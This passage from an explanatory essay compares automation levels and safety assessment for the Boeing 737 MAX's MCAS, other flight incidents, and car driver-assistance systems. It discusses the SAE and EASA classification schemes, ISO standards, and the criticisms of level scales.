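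√(74² − 62²) ≈ 40 mph

The NTSB's more detailed calculation gives 39 mph. The agency cites research in which the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision fell from about 76 percent at 74 mph to less than 1 percent at 39 mph. A system that barely meets the standard, by braking at the last instant, would achieve almost none of this reduction.

Emergency braking sometimes fails to act, but the NTSB cites several studies in which it reduced crashes. The evidence that adding continuous steering reduces crashes is weaker. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems against similar cars with only crash avoidance features, and found no lower crash rate for the Level 2 cars.

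### Fixed rules and learned perception

MCAS followed a fixed rule that used a few inputs, chiefly the angle of attack and the Mach number. Engineers can list the ways each input might fail (it can stick, drift, jump or disappear) and test the rule against each failure. Boeing could have found the danger of a stuck sensor this way.

The list can still be incomplete. Airbus's engineers reviewed, simulated and tested the A330's software in the early 1990s without considering repeated spikes at that interval. But once investigators found the flaw, Airbus could remove it from every aircraft, and the ATSB could conclude that the same type of accident would not happen again.

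A car's camera system has the harder task of deciding whether a pattern of light is a stopped car, a shadow or a picture on the back of a lorry. Engineers cannot write a rule for every case, so manufacturers generally train a neural network, a program that learns from large numbers of labelled examples. The network tends to make errors in scenes unlike those examples, and nobody can list all such scenes in advance. If it misses a stopped car at night, more training may correct that error without showing how many other scenes it would still get wrong.

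The difference is one of degree, because cars also use fixed rules. For example, Ford decided not to let adaptive cruise control slow for stationary vehicles above a set speed, and the effect of this rule was predictable.

### How each industry assesses risk

Aircraft designers work out how rare a failure must be from the worst effect it could have. The "hazardous" class, between the "major" and "catastrophic" classes that mattered for MCAS, has a usual limit of one failure per ten million flight hours. The ATSB put the Qantas flaw in this class. The flaw had affected an aircraft's path once in more than 28 million flight hours, so it was within the limit, despite more than 100 injuries.

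However, one event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. Based on a 95 percent confidence interval, the true rate could have been as high as one in five million hours, twice the limit.

These targets also work better for parts that wear out or break at random than for software, which fails the same way whenever the same conditions arise. Aviation authorities therefore require stricter development and testing, rather than a failure probability, for software whose errors could have worse effects, usually under a standard called DO-178C. An optimistic severity rating, like the one Boeing gave MCAS, weakens both the probability targets and the scrutiny of the software.

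The car industry divides the problem between two standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software error. Engineers rate each hazard on three points:

- severity, from no injuries to fatal ones;
- exposure, or how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter;
- controllability, or how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

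Together these set one of four integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. A fault that steers the car sharply at motorway speed would normally be rated D, because it can kill, cars are often on motorways, and few drivers could correct it in time. Apart from trivial cases, a fault belongs in the easiest class to control only if at least 99 percent of drivers should be able to avoid the harm. The standard therefore relies on an estimate of human performance, as Boeing's assessment did, and overestimating it would again lead to a less reliable design.

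ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. The danger may come from the limits of sensors or algorithms, or from misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from those they find, and test widely for ones they have not thought of. The standard sets no target equivalent to one failure in a billion hours, because nobody knows how many dangerous situations remain undiscovered.

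Most of the failures described here combine a fault with a design that handled it badly.

| Event | What went wrong in a part | What the design did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX crashes | A sensor gave a false angle | Repeated the nose-down command |
| Qantas 72 | A data unit sent spikes | Accepted a spike after 1.2 seconds |
| JetBlue 1230 (suspected) | A particle corrupted data in a computer | Let the error reach the elevators |
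| Tesla recall, 2021 | Two chips lost communication | Misjudged other vehicles' speed |
| Philadelphia crash | No known fault | Did not recognise a stopped car as a threat |

Only the Philadelphia crash falls almost entirely within the scope of ISO 21448. It also involved foreseeable misuse, because the driver was probably looking at a phone. An assessment limited to broken parts could have passed the Ford's system without covering the circumstances of this crash.

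### Room to recover

Altitude gives a crew room to recover from a wrong action. Qantas 72 lost less than 2 percent of its altitude in the first upset, and JetBlue 1230 lost about 0.3 percent. Lion Air 610 was at only about 5,000 feet for much of its flight, so the crew had very little room to recover from the final dive.

But altitude does not protect people in the cabin from sudden movements, which caused nearly all the harm on the Qantas and JetBlue flights within seconds. No response by the pilots could have prevented that harm, but seat belts would have prevented much of it.

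A car has far less space to the side. In a lane 3.7 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.9 metres on each side. If the steering pulls it sideways at a gentle 1 metre per second squared, it reaches the lane line in:

√(2 × 0.9 ÷ 1) ≈ 1.3 seconds

In a hard swerve, at 3 metres per second squared, it takes less than 0.8 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel the pull and resist it in that time, but a driver using a hands-free system probably would not.

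When a car brakes unnecessarily, the risk of a rear-end collision depends on the gap behind it, which the following driver controls. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars need to be at least 1.5 seconds apart, or 45 metres at 108 km/h. Many drivers follow more closely than that. In many models, the driver of the braking car can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, but has to realise within a second or so that the hazard is not real.

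When driver assistance fails to act, the driver's room to recover is the distance at which they can first see the obstacle. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB estimated that a driver at the 45 mph limit would have had a clear view of the stopped car for nearly eight seconds. At 72 mph, a driver would cover the same distance in about five seconds. Unlike a flight crew that has lost height, a driver cannot regain this distance, but braking early can stop the car before it reaches the obstacle.

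## What a single scale of levels leaves out

Under SAE's rules, the original MCAS, the redesigned MCAS and automatic emergency braking all belong at Level 0 because none of them takes over part of the flying or driving on a sustained basis. The level does not indicate how much harm each can do. The original MCAS could keep pushing the nose down until the crew could no longer counter it with the elevator, while the redesigned version stops after one command and emergency braking usually ends within seconds.

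### From ten steps to four functions

Engineers were ranking automation long before SAE did. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a ten-step scale in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the form that later authors usually reprint, the steps are roughly:

1. The human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
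3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the human.

Up to step 5, the computer does nothing without the human's consent. From step 7 it acts without consent, and the steps differ mainly in how much the human finds out. MCAS would be at about step 9 because it acted without requesting the pilots' approval or alerting them. It falls short of step 10 because the pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches. A Level 2 car would be at about step 7 because it steers without requesting approval but shows the driver that it is on.

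Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks MCAS above Level 2 driver assistance, but on SAE's scale MCAS is at Level 0. Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes how the human and the computer make one decision, however small, whereas SAE's describes how much of the driving the system takes over.

A single scale poorly describes a system that is highly automatic in one respect and not in another. An aircraft's weather radar, for example, gathers information automatically but leaves the pilots to choose a route around the storm. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore uses separate scales for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each running from fully manual to fully automatic.

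The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Its rationale was that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A designer would choose a provisional level of automation for each function, consider its effect on the operator's workload, awareness and skills, and then consider reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

| Function | Original MCAS | Level 2 car |
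|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Fully automatic, with the angle of attack from one sensor | Shared; the car tracks lane lines and vehicles ahead, and the driver watches for everything else |
| Analysing it | Fully automatic; compares the angle with a threshold | Shared; the driver has to recognise hazards the car does not |
| Deciding | Fully automatic | Shared; the car chooses each steering and speed correction, and the driver chooses the set speed and when to use the system |
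| Acting | Fully automatic until a pilot trims | Almost fully automatic until the driver intervenes |

With MCAS, the pilot had no part in the process until the stabilizer was moving. An error in the first function carried through to the other three. Most crews had no display of the angle the software was using.

A Level 2 car automates some functions more than others. It does nearly all the steering and speed control but only some of the information gathering, so the driver has to notice what the car misses while having little else to do. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's steering and speed control worked as designed, but neither the car nor its driver responded to the stopped vehicle in time.

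The four ratings are more informative than a single level, but they barely reflect Boeing's redesign of MCAS. Boeing added a second sensor to the information gathering, a comparison of the two sensors to the analysis, a limit of one activation to the decision, and a limit on total movement to the action. All four functions are still fully automatic, so their ratings did not change. The model measures only how much of a function is automatic, and the 737 MAX needed better safeguards with the same amount of automation.

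Such models may also be poor predictors of what people will do. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that human factors models had "shown little utility in predicting performance outcomes". They cited their own paper, which was still in preparation, and running an industrial plant differs from flying or driving. Their experience is still a reason to use the four functions to describe a system rather than to forecast how its operators will perform.

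### Three criticisms of level scales

In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) argue forcefully against using SAE's levels for cars. Both had studied how people work with automation in aviation and military operations. They focus mostly on Level 2 and mention MCAS only as a recent reminder of what can go wrong.

Canellas and Haga object that the levels describe only the machine. The levels' names run from "No Driving Automation" to "Full Driving Automation", and only Level 1, "Driver Assistance", mentions the driver. Canellas and Haga argue that a car and its driver are a team, so a useful classification would describe how the two work together.

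Canellas and Haga also object to the job that Level 2 leaves for the driver. The standard assigns the driver "the remainder" of the driving task, meaning whatever the system does not do. They call this leftover allocation, in which engineers automate as much as the technology permits and assume that a person can manage the rest. But people may not do the remaining job well. At Level 2 it is mostly monitoring, and researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep that up for long. The driver has too little to do until something goes wrong, then too much, and gets less and less practice at driving.

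In one analogy, the driver is part of a two-person team in which only the other member has the instructions. The driver has been told that this teammate may stop without notice, and that the driver must then finish the work at once and will be at fault for any failure. Most people would want to watch such a teammate constantly, and might find it easier to do the job alone.

The comparison fits the two BlueCruise crashes well but exaggerates slightly. Level 2 drivers know how to drive, so they already know most of what they need, but they have no reliable way to tell when they are about to have to take over. The 737 MAX crews were worse off in this respect, because they did not know that their aircraft had the system that overrode them.

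A third criticism is that a numbered scale makes the highest level look like the goal. In a 2020 paper posted by STS Roundtable, computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that one-dimensional levels cover only situations in which more automation means less human control. In his view, even the four-function model implies that full automation is the aim. Garmin's Autoland is a good counterexample to the trade-off between automation and human control, because it can land an aircraft by itself and a pilot can still cancel it immediately.

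Sheridan also had doubts about how people used his scale. Shneiderman quotes him as saying in 2000 that the level descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected". In 2018, according to Canellas and Haga, he wrote that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and cited the categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that did not suit their context.

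### How well SAE's defence holds up

SAE defends its levels as a vocabulary. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* calls them "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". On that basis, the label "Level 3" describes what the system and the user are each supposed to do, not whether the feature is safer than a Level 2 feature.

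Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, made a more practical argument in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). She said the levels are a convention that "could be other than it is", but are comprehensive and consistent. She added that critics could not have these arguments without the standard's shared terms. The early commentary on MCAS supports her point, since much of it went wrong because people used "autopilot" for several different things.

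The standard defines every level by what the human and the system are each expected to do, and the first purpose it lists is to clarify the driver's role. The criticism that the levels describe only the machine is therefore mostly wrong. Wendling gives an example in which the human's role alone decides the level. A driverless car is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and has to cross a double yellow line to pass it. The car is at Level 3 if someone in an operations centre steers it around with a joystick, but at Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car steers itself.

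Canellas and Haga have a point about most of the names, though, and their criticism may fit the standard's early history better. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes the standard as starting with common technical terms and later expanding to include the human's roles.

The criticism about leftover work still holds, because the standard assigns people a role without addressing whether they can perform it. SAE can fairly reply that the standard describes a division of labour and doesn't recommend it. Wendling pointed out that other SAE committees write guidance on driver monitoring and on how cars communicate with drivers. That is a sensible way to organise the work, but it means a manufacturer can correctly label a feature Level 2 without showing that drivers can supervise it.

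SAE is partly responsible for the belief that a higher level is better. Wendling said the standard was "not really aimed at the general public", but its guiding principles include being useful in "law, media, and public discourse". SAE also published a simplified version for lay readers, and Wendling expected an icon for the levels to appear eventually on the window stickers of new cars. People who see a scale from 0 to 5 on a sticker will naturally take 5 as the best score. The standard's headings read "Level or Category", and "Category 2" would carry the same definition with less suggestion of a ranking.

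The committee's designers could not find a correct way to show object and event detection and response in the graphic. This is the part of driving that a Level 2 system does incompletely and a Level 3 system does in full. That difference matters most to a driver, so a buyer who looks only at the graphic could miss the main reason for watching the road.

### How Europe classifies AI in aircraft

European regulators are building a scale for artificial intelligence (AI) in aviation that puts more weight on who has authority. EASA (2026) described its main categories in a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. Level 0 AI processes information without dealing directly with a user or affecting a decision. Level 1 assists a human, Level 2 cooperates or collaborates with one, and Level 3 operates with little or no real-time human involvement.

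In March 2024, EASA published more detailed guidance that splits each of Levels 1 to 3 in two and rates how much authority is left to the end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. The last column below roughly matches each category to SAE's levels.

| EASA category | What the AI does | End user's authority | Nearest SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full | Level 0 with warnings |
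| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | Level 0 with advice |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Level 1 or 2 |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks with the user | Partial | None close |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user steps in after an alert | Limited | Level 3 |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable | Level 4 or 5 |

The second column closely follows the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues, from gathering information at 1A to acting at Level 2. But EASA arranges the functions as successive levels on a single scale, which cannot show a system that acts with great freedom on very little information.

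3A only partly matches SAE Level 3. Both rely on an alert to bring the human back, but a Level 3 driver can take over at any time for any reason, while EASA limits a 3A user to overriding the system when safety requires it.

The two scales also serve different purposes. SAE's level depends on which feature is engaged, so it can change several times during a journey, and it imposes no requirements. EASA's level is fixed at the highest capability the system offers and helps determine how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA explains that it classifies AI by authority and then adjusts the requirements for safety impact, as it does with conventional systems. A system with little authority over something dangerous can therefore still face strict requirements, whereas SAE's levels don't measure potential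 harm.

Much of this is still a proposal. In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second proposal is due to connect them to existing aviation rules. In June, EASA (2026) released new draft guidance that extends to Level 3, including operations where the human is remote or absent, and took comments until August.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI any operational authority in safety-critical work, "even limited". It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. The association's concern about systems that nobody can inspect is reasonable, but conventional software already has authority over the controls. Airbus's hard limits can block a pilot's command, and MCAS moved the stabilizer against one.

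MCAS would fall outside EASA's scheme, which does not cover conventional software that follows fixed rules. If someone classified it anyway, it would be at least Level 2, because it decided and acted by itself. But Level 2 requires a user who oversees the system and can override everything it does, and the 737 MAX pilots didn't know the system was there. EASA tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher level, which here would be 3A.

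However, EASA also tells applicants to classify a system by the user's overall task and avoid splitting it into small functions, because splitting it could raise the level on account of functions the user "is not supposed to oversee or supervise". Boeing thought of MCAS as that kind of function. A manufacturer could follow this advice in good faith, treat something like MCAS as a detail of flying by hand, and never give it its own level. The ordinary safety assessment would then have to identify any hazards it posed.

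### Six systems compared

A profile can include separate ratings for characteristics that a single level combines or leaves out. The table rates six systems on five of these characteristics. SAE levels apply to the aircraft functions only by analogy, and the "high", "moderate" and "low" ratings are judgements based on how each system works.

| System | SAE level | Share of the task | Power to resist the human | Visibility to the human | Time allowed for takeover | Fallback |
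|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MCAS | 0 | Very small | High; repeats after each correction, and the column does not stop it | Very low; absent from the manual, with no alert of its own | About 4 seconds, by the certification assumption | The pilot |
| Redesigned MCAS | 0 | Very small | Low; acts once, and the column can counter it | Moderate; pilots train on it | No short deadline | Shuts itself off; the pilot is already flying |
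| Supervised autopilot | 2 | Large | Low; disconnects with a button | High; the crew switch it on and select its task | None guaranteed; often minutes at cruising height | The pilot |
| Emergency braking | 0 | Very small | Moderate; up to full braking, but many cars let the driver cancel it | Low until it acts, then obvious | None | The driver, who is already driving |
| Level 2 | 2 | Large | Low; the driver can steer, brake or cancel | High that it is on, low for what it has failed to detect | None guaranteed | The driver |
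| Level 3 | 3 | All of it, within set conditions | Low; the driver can take over at once | High; it asks the driver to take over | Normally at least 10 seconds under United Nations rules | The driver; the car stops if nobody responds |

The share of the task is the column closest to the SAE level, but it predicts the other columns poorly. The original MCAS had the smallest share and the most power to resist the pilot. Level 3 has the largest share and gives the human the longest guaranteed notice of the three car systems. Wendling argued that a Level 3 car cannot sensibly hand over to its user in the middle of an emergency, so it has to deal with anything urgent itself. Level 3 therefore requires less of its user in an emergency than Level 2 does, even though it does more of the driving.

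#### The two versions of MCAS

The original and redesigned MCAS have the same level, purpose and share of the flying, but they differ in every other column.

These differences also reinforce one another. In the original version, a pilot who didn't know about MCAS took longer to diagnose the problem, and MCAS could act again during the delay. In the redesigned aircraft, an equally slow pilot faces at most one MCAS command and can hold the nose up against it with the column. Adding up separate ratings for each weakness would therefore understate the original hazard.

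#### An autopilot and a Level 2 car

An autopilot with autothrottle and a Level 2 car are both at Level 2 and have similar entries in most columns. The important difference is how much time the human has to respond.

The same lapse of attention is much more dangerous in a car than in an aircraft at cruising altitude. If the autopilot disconnects in level flight at 37,000 feet, the crew can usually take a minute to work out why. At the speed she was travelling, the driver in the Philadelphia crash had about five seconds between a clear view of the stopped car and the impact. A crew also normally has two pilots, who train for autopilot disconnections.

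The extra time that pilots have to respond, compared with drivers, shrinks near the ground. During an automatic landing in fog, the crew may have only seconds to decide whether to climb away. So the autopilot's rating for time should be a range, and a single entry for "autopilot" hides some of the same variation that a single level does.

### Whether a profile would have caught MCAS

By the time Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, it had most of the facts needed to fill in the first row of the table. These included the facts that MCAS bypassed the column switch, that an indicator light had been rejected, and that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

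Boeing also had an obvious comparison for MCAS in the 737's older speed trim system, which moves the same stabilizer but lets a pilot stop its nose-down movement by pulling on the control column. The two functions would have looked alike in most table columns but clearly different under "power to resist". A reviewer who saw them side by side would have had good reason to ask what would happen if MCAS acted on a false reading.

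The profile could also have changed how people interpreted MCAS's invisibility to the crew. Mark Forkner treated it as a reason to leave MCAS out of the manual, but it is a warning when listed beside an entry stating that the pilot is the fallback. A simple rule would have caught this combination: safety must not depend on the crew responding quickly to a function they cannot see.

EASA's 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask companies proposing AI a similar question: "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" That would have been a good question to ask about MCAS, but Boeing could have answered yes, citing its simulator tests and the long-standing guidance on pilots' reaction times.

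The main reason to doubt that a profile would have prevented the crashes is that the people filling it in would have had the same beliefs that led them to rate the failure "major". Michael Teal, who approved the low-speed version, did not know that MCAS could activate repeatedly. He could honestly have rated its power to resist the pilot as low, because a pilot could trim away a single command. SAE's levels have a similar weakness, since manufacturers assign them from their own account of the design. A profile would help only if someone independent checked the entries, preferably by failing a sensor in a simulator with all the resulting alerts switched on.

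The test is also too easy in hindsight, because anyone choosing the headings now knows how MCAS failed and will include the ones that expose it. A fairer test is whether the same headings would raise false alarms about other systems, and they probably would. A car's electronic stability control would look worrying because it is almost invisible to the driver, acts faster than anyone could respond, and in many cars cannot be switched off completely, yet it prevents many crashes. The five columns do not include how often a system acts wrongly or how much harm results, so they cannot replace a hazard assessment. They are more useful for deciding which of the assessment's assumptions to check first.

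A profile is also much harder to use than a level. If each of the five ratings had only three grades, there would be 243 possible combinations, compared with SAE's six levels. A legislator can write a rule for Level 3 cars, and a driver can remember that Level 2 means watching the road. Five separate ratings would be of little use to either of them. Two engineers might well also disagree about whether a system's visibility was low or moderate.

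EASA's approach is a reasonable compromise, with one rating for the division of authority and another for the harm a failure could cause. Carmakers already use ratings that could support something similar. They assign SAE levels to features, and under ISO 26262 they rate hazards caused by electrical and electronic faults from A to D. But the ISO 26262 ratings apply to individual hazards rather than whole features, and car buyers seldom see them.
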